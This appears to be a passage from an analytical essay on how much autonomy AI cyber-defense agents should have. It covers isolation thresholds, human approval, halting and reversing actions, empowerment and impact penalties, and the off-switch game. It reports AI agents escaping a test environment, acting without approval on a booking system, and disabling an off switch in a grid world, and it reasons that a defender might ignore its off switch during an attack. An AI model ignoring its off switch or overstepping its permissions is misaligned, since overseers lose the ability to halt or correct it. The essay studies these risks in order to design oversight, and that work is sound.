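| First access to the directory server | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Investigation of one alert | About 75 minutes on average | Prophet Security |
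| Containment with automation | 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Containment by hand | 16 hours | ReliaQuest |

By these figures, a typical intruder reaches a second machine before anyone has finished investigating the first alert. A team that started immediately could still act before the intruder reached the domain controller, but teams often start later. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports a load of 3,000 or more alerts a day and says that many organizations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

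People can't respond in time to the fastest attacks. In one 2025 intrusion, CrowdStrike saw data leaving the network within four minutes of first access. The 2026 Threat Hunting Report (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

All these companies sell products or services that they say speed up response. ReliaQuest's 16 hours is especially doubtful, because its press release gives the figure as a maximum in one place and an average in another. For 2024, ReliaQuest had reported 6.3 hours.

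Many attacks also last much longer than the breakout times suggest. The median intrusion lasted three days in Sophos's cases and 14 days in those of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A person often has time to intervene if an early alert reveals the attack. Sophos found no major change in attackers' behavior due to AI, but its cases end in October 2025, and Dotterrer and colleagues expect attacks to proceed as fast as a language model can generate text.

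Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. Mandiant also found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent.

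### When isolating a host beats doing nothing

A simple calculation shows how sure the defender should be before it isolates a host. Let p be the chance that the host is compromised, which the defender estimates from its alerts and how often such alerts are real. Let C be the harm done by isolating a healthy host. Let L be the loss prevented by isolating a compromised host, minus the disruption that isolation causes.

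On average, isolating the host prevents a loss of pL and costs (1 − p)C. It beats doing nothing when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

The dollar figures here are invented to show how the rule works. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $200 and isolating a compromised one saves $50,000, one correct isolation covers the cost of 250 mistaken ones, and the threshold is 200/50,200, or about 0.4%. For a key server, where a mistake costs $500,000 and a correct isolation saves $2 million, one correct isolation covers only four mistaken ones, and the threshold is 500,000/2,500,000, or 20%.

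Because so few alerts come from real attacks, p may be only about 1% even after a very accurate test. That is high enough to justify isolating the laptop but far too low for the server. If a second, independent source agrees, p can rise to about 50%, which is high enough for both.

Microsoft's automatic containment acts only above 99% confidence, far above either threshold. One likely reason is that a vendor doesn't know what an outage costs each customer, and customers may turn the feature off after a few bad mistakes. A company that knows what an outage would cost it could let its defender act on weaker evidence.

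The rule assumes that mistakes are separate and their costs add up. If a faulty detection rule flagged all 1,000 hosts at once, the company would stop working, and the damage would be much more than 1,000 times $200. The company therefore needs hourly caps as well as a threshold.

### When it is better to wait for a person

A defender can also ask a person to check before it acts. Assume the reviewer never makes a mistake but takes long enough that isolation can then save only a share s of L. The reviewer never isolates a healthy host, so waiting does no harm when the alarm is false.

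- Acting now is worth pL − (1 − p)C.
- Waiting is worth psL.

Waiting is better when s > 1 − (1 − p)C/(pL). For the server at p = 0.5, acting now is worth $1 million minus $250,000, or $750,000. Waiting is worth $1 million times s, so it is better when s is above 0.75.

| Chance that the host is compromised | Laptop: waiting wins if it can still save more than | Server: waiting wins if it can still save more than |
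|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% of the loss | Any of the loss |
| 20% | 98.4% | Any of the loss |
| 50% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 99.96% | 97% |

At 1%, isolating the laptop is better than doing nothing, but a quick check by a person is better still. At 50%, there is almost no reason to ask about the laptop, but the decision about the server depends on how quickly someone answers.

If the share that can be saved falls steadily from 100% to zero over the 3.4 hours that Sophos's intruders took to reach the directory server, a 75-minute investigation would leave about 63%, so the defender should isolate the server immediately at p = 0.5. Prophet Security's respondents who use AI report that it shortens investigations by about a third on average. That would cut the investigation to 50 minutes and leave about 75%, making acting and waiting almost equally good. In practice, the share doesn't fall this steadily.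 Waiting may do almost no harm for hours and then a great deal within minutes, once encryption begins.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer approves 90% of the correct isolations and 10% of the mistaken ones, waiting is better for the server at p = 0.5 only when s is above about 0.86.

A reviewer who approves everything out of habit is worse than no reviewer, because the company makes the same mistakes and loses time. With s at 0.75, asking such a reviewer about the server is worth $500,000, compared with $750,000 for acting now. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) describes an analyst who trusts an AI tool as a bigger risk than a bad tool. Reviewers who receive dozens of requests a day, nearly all correct, are likely to start approving out of habit. A company can test for this by occasionally inserting a request that reviewers should refuse.

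The defender can also isolate the host first and have a person check soon afterwards. If the reviewer reconnects a healthy server fast enough to cut the cost of a mistake from $500,000 to $50,000, the threshold falls from 20% to about 2.4%. This works only if the reviewer can undo the effects of the action. Reconnecting a server restores service but may not bring back customers who ordered elsewhere.

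### Sorting actions by their consequences

Few companies could put reliable dollar figures on every host, so they sort actions into categories instead. Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel told IT-Online that he decides what to automate based on the consequences of each action. An agent can gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval. It has less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what. Some actions need approval, and others should be prohibited entirely.

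For the 1,000-host company, this might give four levels of authority:

| Authority | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | Collect evidence, isolate one employee's laptop, block a known malicious website | Staff can undo the action in minutes, and it affects few people |
| Act, then have a person check promptly | Contain a stolen administrator's account | Delay is dangerous, but a mistake locks out someone the company may need |
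| Ask first | Isolate the order server, wipe a laptop | The action interrupts the whole business or nobody can undo it |
| Never | Delete backups, change its own permissions | An intruder who captured the defender would gain too much |

Slankamenac wants the company's leaders to decide which processes must not stop and where they will accept that 1% or 2% of automatic actions are mistakes someone has to reverse. That error rate is much stricter than necessary in the invented laptop example, where isolation would still be worthwhile if only one laptop in 200 were infected. But employees whose laptops are repeatedly isolated for no reason may look for ways around the defender.

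A fixed category also doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. When the evidence is strong and nobody is awake to approve, waiting for permission to isolate the order server could do more harm than isolating it by mistake. The company could decide in advance that the defender may isolate the server if two independent sources agree and nobody answers within 15 minutes. It would have to program this exception into the action broker. An intruder might then try to keep the reviewers busy, so the request should go to several people.

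### Automation levels in Microsoft's product

Existing products already offer such choices. Microsoft's software labels each piece of evidence malicious, suspicious or harmless, and then either takes the matching action or waits for approval, depending on the customer's settings. CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022) lists five settings:

- no automated response
- approval for actions in all folders
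- approval except in temporary folders
- approval only in core folders
- full automation

The middle settings sort actions by the file's location. A mistake in a temporary folder usually does little harm, but removing a file from a core system folder may stop the machine from working. A company can choose a different setting for each group of machines.

The three middle settings allow more automatic action than their names suggest. According to Microsoft, automatic attack disruption can still contain machines under these settings without approval. To exempt a group from automatic containment, the customer must choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of machines. A company that chose a middle setting for its order server, expecting a person to approve every action, could find the server contained without approval during an attack.

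### Giving the defender more autonomy over time

Microsoft has gradually moved its customers towards full automation. Its *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that full automation is the default for customers who joined on or after August 16, 2020 and haven't set up groups of machines. An announcement in *auto investigation & remediation*, a collection of Microsoft blog posts, extended this default to existing customers who had opted into previews, whose earlier default had required approval for every repair.

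Security teams take a similar approach with language models, according to Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an article promoting the security company Exaforce. Most begin by having the AI investigate and recommend an action for an analyst to approve. As the AI repeatedly reaches correct conclusions about common alerts, they let it act alone within limits.

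A good record takes many cases to establish. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making 300 correct recommendations in a row. A large company might get 300 recommendations about laptops in a few months, but it might not face 300 decisions about isolating its order server even over decades. The record therefore provides the least evidence about rare, costly decisions. Past accuracy on ordinary alerts also doesn't show how the agent would handle an intruder who is trying to mislead it.

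Full autonomy still seems uncommon. In an undated survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 14% of security professionals said their AI could take some repair actions independently, 70% said it needed human approval and 13% said it only made recommendations. Respondents may not have counted older automation, such as Microsoft's, as AI.

### Australia's notice of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the intelligence agency that includes the ACSC, published a notice about AI agents. It was responding to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. ASD noted that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards for the test. It said AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", but warned organizations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended.

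ASD's main advice on autonomy is to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand only as confidence and safeguards improve. People should approve high-impact or sensitive actions. Organizations should also set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do alone, and make sure people can review the agents' actions, reverse them where necessary, and interrupt or halt the agents.

The July notice leaves more room for an autonomous defender than the guidance the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued with its partners in May. When it introduced that guidance, ASD (2026) told organizations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The July notice still refers readers to the May guidance, so it isn't a replacement, but it describes how an agent's authority could grow.

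ASD doesn't define "high-impact" or set a time limit for approval. Isolating the order server would surely count as high-impact, though isolating one laptop probably wouldn't. Under a strict reading, a company following the notice would have to wait when nobody was available to approve a high-impact action, and accept the losses from the delay.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small incident in August in which an AI assistant changed a gym-booking system without approval to reserve classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. A network defender can also be unable to reverse its actions, since the right to take an action doesn't always include the right to undo it. Someone with the right to undo the defender's actions therefore has to be available whenever it may act.

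### A defender cut off from its operators

Sometimes the defender can't ask a human for approval. A NATO research group planned for this when designing agents to protect military vehicles, ships and drones. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an enemy has already compromised some of the computers on board. The enemy may also be jamming communications, or the crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Nobody on board is likely to have the skills or time to defend the computers, and a drone has no crew.

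The agent has to detect malware, plan a response and carry it out mostly alone. It may delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where the agent runs and only as military rules of engagement allow. A remote controller, either a person or an automated command system, can observe and direct the agent, change its actions and update its software whenever communications work.

Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, and say commanders have to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This is the same comparison as in the threshold rule. If no reviewer can answer before the damage is done, s is zero, and the agent should act whenever p exceeds C/(C + L). But C may also include lives, for example if the agent disables a computer that steers a moving vehicle.

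Limiting the agent to its own computer restricts the damage it can do, even when nobody can supervise it. The same limit would be a problem for the 1,000-host company, where the defender has to act on whichever machines the intruder reaches.

Two other features of the NATO design make supervision harder. The agent has to hide from enemy malware, which could make its actions harder for its own side to see. It also has to keep learning because enemy malware changes quickly, so after a long period without contact it might behave differently from the version its developers tested.

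An ordinary company can also lose contact with its defender, for instance when an attack takes down its internet connection. Losing contact shouldn't automatically give the defender more authority, because an intruder could then cut the connection on purpose. The company could let the defender continue with actions that never needed approval, such as isolating laptops, and require evidence beyond the loss of contact before making any exception for the order server. A military commander may have to accept more risk, since a vehicle that waits for instructions could be lost.

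### Who may halt the defender or reverse its actions

The 1,000-host company could let any analyst on duty halt the defender without a manager's approval. If the defender were wrongly isolating ten laptops an hour, it could isolate more while the analyst looked for a manager. But a halt also helps an intruder, who might steal an analyst's account to trigger one. The company could limit a halt by one analyst to 30 minutes and require a second person to extend it. The system should alert the rest of the team to every halt.

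Halting the defender should stop new actions without undoing old ones. If a halt released every isolated host, the intruder could use it to reconnect the infected laptop. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* lists "fail-safe defaults" among the recommendations in the May guidance. For a defender, the safe default is usually to keep isolated hosts isolated, except where a machine is needed to keep people safe.

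The halt may also interrupt a task. If the defender has reset the directory's master key once and scheduled the second reset, someone has to carry out that second reset, or the stolen key will keep working. The defender should therefore keep a list of unfinished tasks outside its own memory, where staff can read it.

People should decide on reversals one action at a time. Before reconnecting a laptop, an analyst needs evidence that it is clean, because a mistaken release can be as harmful as a missed attack. The manager responsible for orders should have a say in reversing actions on the order server, because they know what another hour of downtime would cost. Microsoft's console lists automatic repairs in one place and lets staff undo them.

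Other software can accidentally reverse the defender's actions. Microsoft warns that some companies run programs that regularly check whether every current employee's account is active. If the defender disabled a stolen account at 2:00, such a program could re-enable it at 2:15 while the intruder was still trying to log in. The company should make these programs skip any account the defender has disabled until a person clears it.

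## Whether network defense requires concentrated control

Even with narrowed credentials, the 1,000-host company's defender can affect most of the network. There is an argument that any defender able to stop the attack must end up controlling the network:

1. An intruder may start on any host, so the defender must be able to act on every host.
2. The signs of an attack are scattered across many systems, so the defender must see all of them.
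3. Expelling an intruder who has reached the domain controller takes a top administrator's rights, so the defender must hold those rights.

These premises are largely right about what a company's defenses need as a whole, but the argument wrongly assumes that one system has to meet all of those needs.

### Dividing the work

Wang and Dechene note that defenders have to protect every part of a network continuously, while an attacker needs only one weak entry point. The company therefore has to cover every host, but it could do so with 1,000 small defenders, each able to isolate only its own machine. An intruder who captured one of these defenders could use it to isolate only a machine the intruder already controlled.

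The weakness of this design is that an intruder with full control of a laptop can switch off its defender. The other hosts then have to act on warnings from one another and refuse the laptop's traffic. A captured defender could send false warnings, so each host might wait until two others agree.

**Combining evidence across segments.** Suppose the company divides its network into ten segments of 100 hosts, each with its own defender. An intruder uses the administrator's stolen credential to log in to three hosts in each segment within an hour. If the alarm threshold is 20 logins an hour, no local defender raises an alarm, because each counts only three of the 30 logins.

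The local defenders could catch this by sending a shared counter the number of logins for each account. The counter doesn't need the full logs or any power to act. In one simulation study that Wang and Dechene cite, agents that exchanged messages did about as well as agents trained with a view of the whole network. But a counter reveals only the patterns it was set up to count. To investigate a new kind of attack, the company still needs a central log store, though the program that searches it needs only read access.

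The premise that defenders must use the highest rights is the hardest to get around, because all ten segments still share one directory. An intruder who controls the directory can reach every segment, however many defenders there are. The company could give its factory a separate directory, but then factory staff who also work elsewhere in the company would need two accounts.

Even so, the top rights can stay with a human administrator, or an action broker can offer a few directory repairs as fixed commands.

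Dividing the network among several defenders also changes how losses are distributed. Suppose any defender has a 10% chance of failing to stop ransomware in the part of the network it protects. A single defender loses all 1,000 hosts in one attack out of ten, or 100 hosts per attack on average. Ten defenders that protect 100 hosts each and fail independently also lose 100 on average, but their chance of losing all 1,000 is only one in ten billion. However, the chance of losing at least one segment rises to 65%. If all ten run the same model and the same attack works against each of them, they fail together, and the company gains almost nothing from dividing the network.

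### Four kinds of control

"Concentrated control" can refer to any of four things, and defense needs them to different degrees.

| Aspect | Meaning | What defense needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which machines and accounts a defender can act on | Every machine within some defender's reach, though not all within the same one's |
| Depth | What it can do to each of them | Isolation and containment almost everywhere; administrator rights for repairs |
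| Duration | How long it holds the power | Constant reading, but top rights only during an expulsion |
| Exclusivity | Whether anyone else can do the same things, or stop it | None |

Wide access is hard to avoid if the company wants a fast response, but it is much less dangerous when the system's powers are limited, for example if it can isolate laptops but not wipe them.

A defender does not need exclusive control to expel an intruder, because the control it takes from the intruder should return to the company's staff. Even if the defender had every other kind of power, the company could still recover from its mistakes as long as people could stop it and reverse what it did. Brokers and the Five Eyes agencies' advice against broad access mainly limit the defender's reach and depth, so the company has to separately protect its ability to stop the defender.

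### Counting control in bits

CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* recommends determining thresholds for authorizing autonomous defenders. A single number for how much control a defender has would make these thresholds easy to write.

One candidate is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced in 2005 as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It treats the agent's actions as messages sent through the world to the agent's own sensors:

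E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is what its sensors read afterwards. I(A; S), the mutual information, is the number of bits of information the sensor reading gives about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Empowerment is zero if the agent can't affect anything it senses.

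*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that the formula for empowerment simplifies to log₂ N when every action has one certain result. N is the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about and observe.

Suppose the defender can isolate any set of the company's 1,000 hosts. Each host is either isolated or connected, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes and the defender has 1,000 bits of empowerment. If it can have at most five hosts isolated at a time, there are about 8.3 trillion outcomes, the number of ways to choose zero to five hosts from 1,000, and the defender has about 42.9 bits of empowerment.

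By this count, the cap removes about 96% of the defender's control, but the count doesn't measure how much damage a defender can do. Suppose a third defender has a single command that isolates all 1,000 hosts at once. It has one bit of control because only two outcomes are possible, all hosts connected or all isolated. That is the lowest count of the three, yet this defender can stop the whole company, while the capped defender can't.

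*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same objection using the example of a button that cuts power to a million houses. The button counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. The paper also notes that an agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does. A detailed log of the defender's actions could therefore raise the defender's empowerment score without giving it any power over the company's machines.

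The count also treats all hosts alike. Permission to isolate one laptop counts as one bit, the same as permission to isolate the domain controller. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies a version of the measure to people and gives its upper limit as T log₂ |A|, which depends on the number of steps (T) and the number of available actions (|A|) but not on what those actions affect.

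The result also depends on how the software packages its commands. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". If the console accepts a list of hosts, one command gives the defender 1,000 bits of empowerment. If it accepts one host per command, the first command gives about 10 bits, and reaching 1,000 bits takes 1,000 commands, or about ten minutes on Microsoft's console.

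Empowerment may be more useful as an alarm than as a threshold. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated how much influence agents actually exerted as they worked. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could administer an online shop. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Although nobody had specified in the software that logging in mattered, the agent's estimated influence averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The negative value is a side effect of the estimation method.

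A similar monitor might notice when a network defender used an administrator's credential it had found in memory, but the monitor would also raise false alarms. On another task, one model scored highly because in 40% of its attempts it visited real websites outside the test, where it did nothing useful.

The company would do better to set permissions by estimating the worst damage each could cause. With the invented costs from the isolation example, mistakenly isolating the key server costs $500,000 and mistakenly isolating five laptops costs $1,000, even though the server permission measures only one bit and the laptop permission nearly 43.

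### Penalizing the defender for gaining or destroying options

A designer could also try to make the defender avoid excessive control by penalizing empowerment directly, but this can backfire. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that an agent might destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

Turner and colleagues proposed a different penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent its main goal and a set of side goals. For each side goal, the agent estimates the best total score it could still achieve after taking an action and the best it could achieve after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

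Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In this formula s is the current situation, a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best attainable score for side goal i. The agent's reward for an action is then

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the main goal, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Scale is normally the sum of the scores attainable after doing nothing.

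Suppose the defender has three side goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing, so Scale is 30. Isolating a laptop lowers one score to 9, for a penalty of 1. Taking a domain administrator's credential raises all three scores to 20, for a penalty of 30. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the defender loses about 0.02 points for isolating the laptop and 0.67 for taking the credential. The penalty discourages gaining power as well as destroying things because it counts increases in the scores as well as decreases.

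This mattered in a small grid world where the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off switch on its way to the goal. The full version of AUP, which looked several steps ahead, did not disable the switch. A version that penalized only losses did, because staying switched on doesn't reduce what an agent can achieve. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead also disabled it unless λ was above 1, and at that setting the agent never reached the goal.

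The agents needed very little guidance about what to protect. In one of the grid worlds, five randomly generated side goals were enough to prevent the damage the researchers were testing for.

Unlike these agents, a network defender has to stop a process that is already under way, such as a ransomware attack. In another of the tests, a pallet was already moving towards a person, and the right behavior was to leave it alone. If the defender left the ransomware attack alone, the intruder would encrypt 1,000 hosts. Stopping the attack therefore greatly changes what is attainable, so the defender's most valuable action gets one of its largest penalties.

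The designer could compare each action with a safe standard response instead of with doing nothing, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests for such penalties in general. The company's written playbook might supply that response. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a successor to AUP that adjusts λ during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This suits frequent errors, such as mistaken laptop isolations, but offers less protection against a lockout of every administrator, where even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

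### The off-switch problem

The dilemma over the emergency account applies to every administrator's account. A defense system that can contain all of them can lock out everyone who could stop it, but an intruder could use any exempt account to avoid containment.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working. The agent can act at once, propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. If the person always chooses well, letting the person decide is never worse than acting at once, because the person blocks only harmful actions. This advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking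 a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

Suppose the defender plans to contain a suspect administrator account. Containing it is worth 10 points if the account is stolen and −10 if it isn't. Being switched off is worth zero.

| Defender's confidence that the account is stolen | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 30% of the time |
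|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

The defender should wait for either person when it is 60% confident, but at 95% it should bypass the one who makes mistakes. A designer could make the defender less confident so that it defers more often, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too uncertain becomes too inefficient to be useful.

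On a network under attack, the person reviewing the defense system's actions may be an intruder using a stolen account, who would approve harmful actions and block useful ones. If the system is 60% confident that an action is useful, waiting for an otherwise perfect reviewer is better than acting unless the chance that the intruder is answering exceeds 40%. At 95% confidence, that limit falls to 5%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the person in its version of the game has no incentive to lie to the machine, but an intruder would have one.

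A defender that reasoned well could therefore conclude that it should ignore its off switch during an attack, when it is also most likely to be hijacked. Language models don't calculate these values explicitly, so the game can't be used to predict what one would do. But the possibility is a good reason to build a switch that works whether or not the defender cooperates.

The company has several ways to do this. Suppose it has six administrators.

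| Arrangement | If the defender is hijacked | If an intruder steals administrators' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can contain all six | It can lock out everyone who could stop it | It can contain every stolen account |
| All six are exempt | Any of the six can stop it | One stolen account is enough for a refuge |
| The defender can contain at most four at once | Two accounts still work, though it may choose to leave the intruder's | It can contain up to four stolen accounts |
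| A separate switch can only halt the defender | Staff can stop it even if it has contained all six | An intruder who captures the switch can turn off the defender but can't administer anything |

The separate switch comes closest to solving the problem, because it keeps the right to stop the defender apart from the right to run the network. It could cancel the broker's credentials from a computer that doesn't use the company's directory for logins. An intruder who took over an exempt administrator's account could do almost anything, whereas one who took over the switch could only stop the defender, an advantage that alerts to staff and a time limit can reduce.

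Halting the defender doesn't release the accounts it has contained, so staff also need a working administrator account. Combining the switch with a cap of four contained accounts would normally leave them with one. If the defender has deliberately left only the intruder's accounts uncontained, staff would have to use the emergency account.

### One supplier, thousands of networks

Each customer can limit the damage within its own network, but nobody may be tracking the total across customers. If a supplier's defense system runs in 5,000 organizations and each lets it isolate ten machines an hour, an attacker who hijacked the supplier could cut off 50,000 machines an hour without exceeding any customer's cap. A trick that fools the model at one customer may also work at the others.

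If the supplier runs the broker, anyone who takes over the supplier may be able to change the caps, but if the customer runs it, the supplier's model can only send requests. The supplier usually updates the sensors too, and a broker can't stop a bad update like CrowdStrike's, so customers also need control over when updates arrive.

Using two suppliers reduces the risk that one failure stops everything. A company could put one supplier's sensor on its laptops and another's on its servers. It would then have to pay for both and combine their records itself, and an attack that crossed from laptops to servers might be harder to recognize.

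Dependence also gives the supplier power over the company, even without any hijacking. A company whose analysts no longer investigate alerts themselves can't easily refuse a price increase or a demand for broader access. It is also vulnerable if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government forbids the sale. The company could find out how dependent it has become by running the network for a day without the defender, using its own staff and playbooks.

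An insider at the supplier, or a government with legal authority over it, could use the defender against the supplier's customers. The customers would notice a mass shutdown immediately, but an order to ignore a particular intruder would be much harder to detect, and neither caps nor a broker could prevent it. A second detection system from an unrelated supplier could reveal the intruder, provided its alerts go directly to people.

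### What an AI changes

Human administrators and existing vendors already hold this kind of power. A domain administrator can lock out the whole company, and the SolarWinds attackers reached thousands of customers without AI. A company that accepts these risks can't consistently reject an AI defender just because it has privileged access.

An AI reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. To lock selected employees out of 5,000 organizations, someone relying on human administrators would need thousands of them to obey. Some would refuse, and others would ask why or tell a journalist. A supplier's central software can already bypass these people, but older software mostly does the same thing in every organization. A language model could read each organization's records, work out which employees mattered, and choose a plausible reason to contain their accounts.

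That kind of work used to take skilled people. The SolarWinds attackers went further into only a small share of the networks their update reached. They may not have wanted more, but each additional network would also have taken operators' time. An attacker who commanded a capable defender inside every customer's network would need far fewer operators.

An AI also has some advantages over a human administrator. The company can give a copy of the model hundreds of improper orders in a test network and count how many it obeys, which it can't do with its staff. A supplier could train the model to refuse such orders, but could also remove that training in a later update. Customers would therefore have to retest the model after every change and keep control of the off switch themselves.
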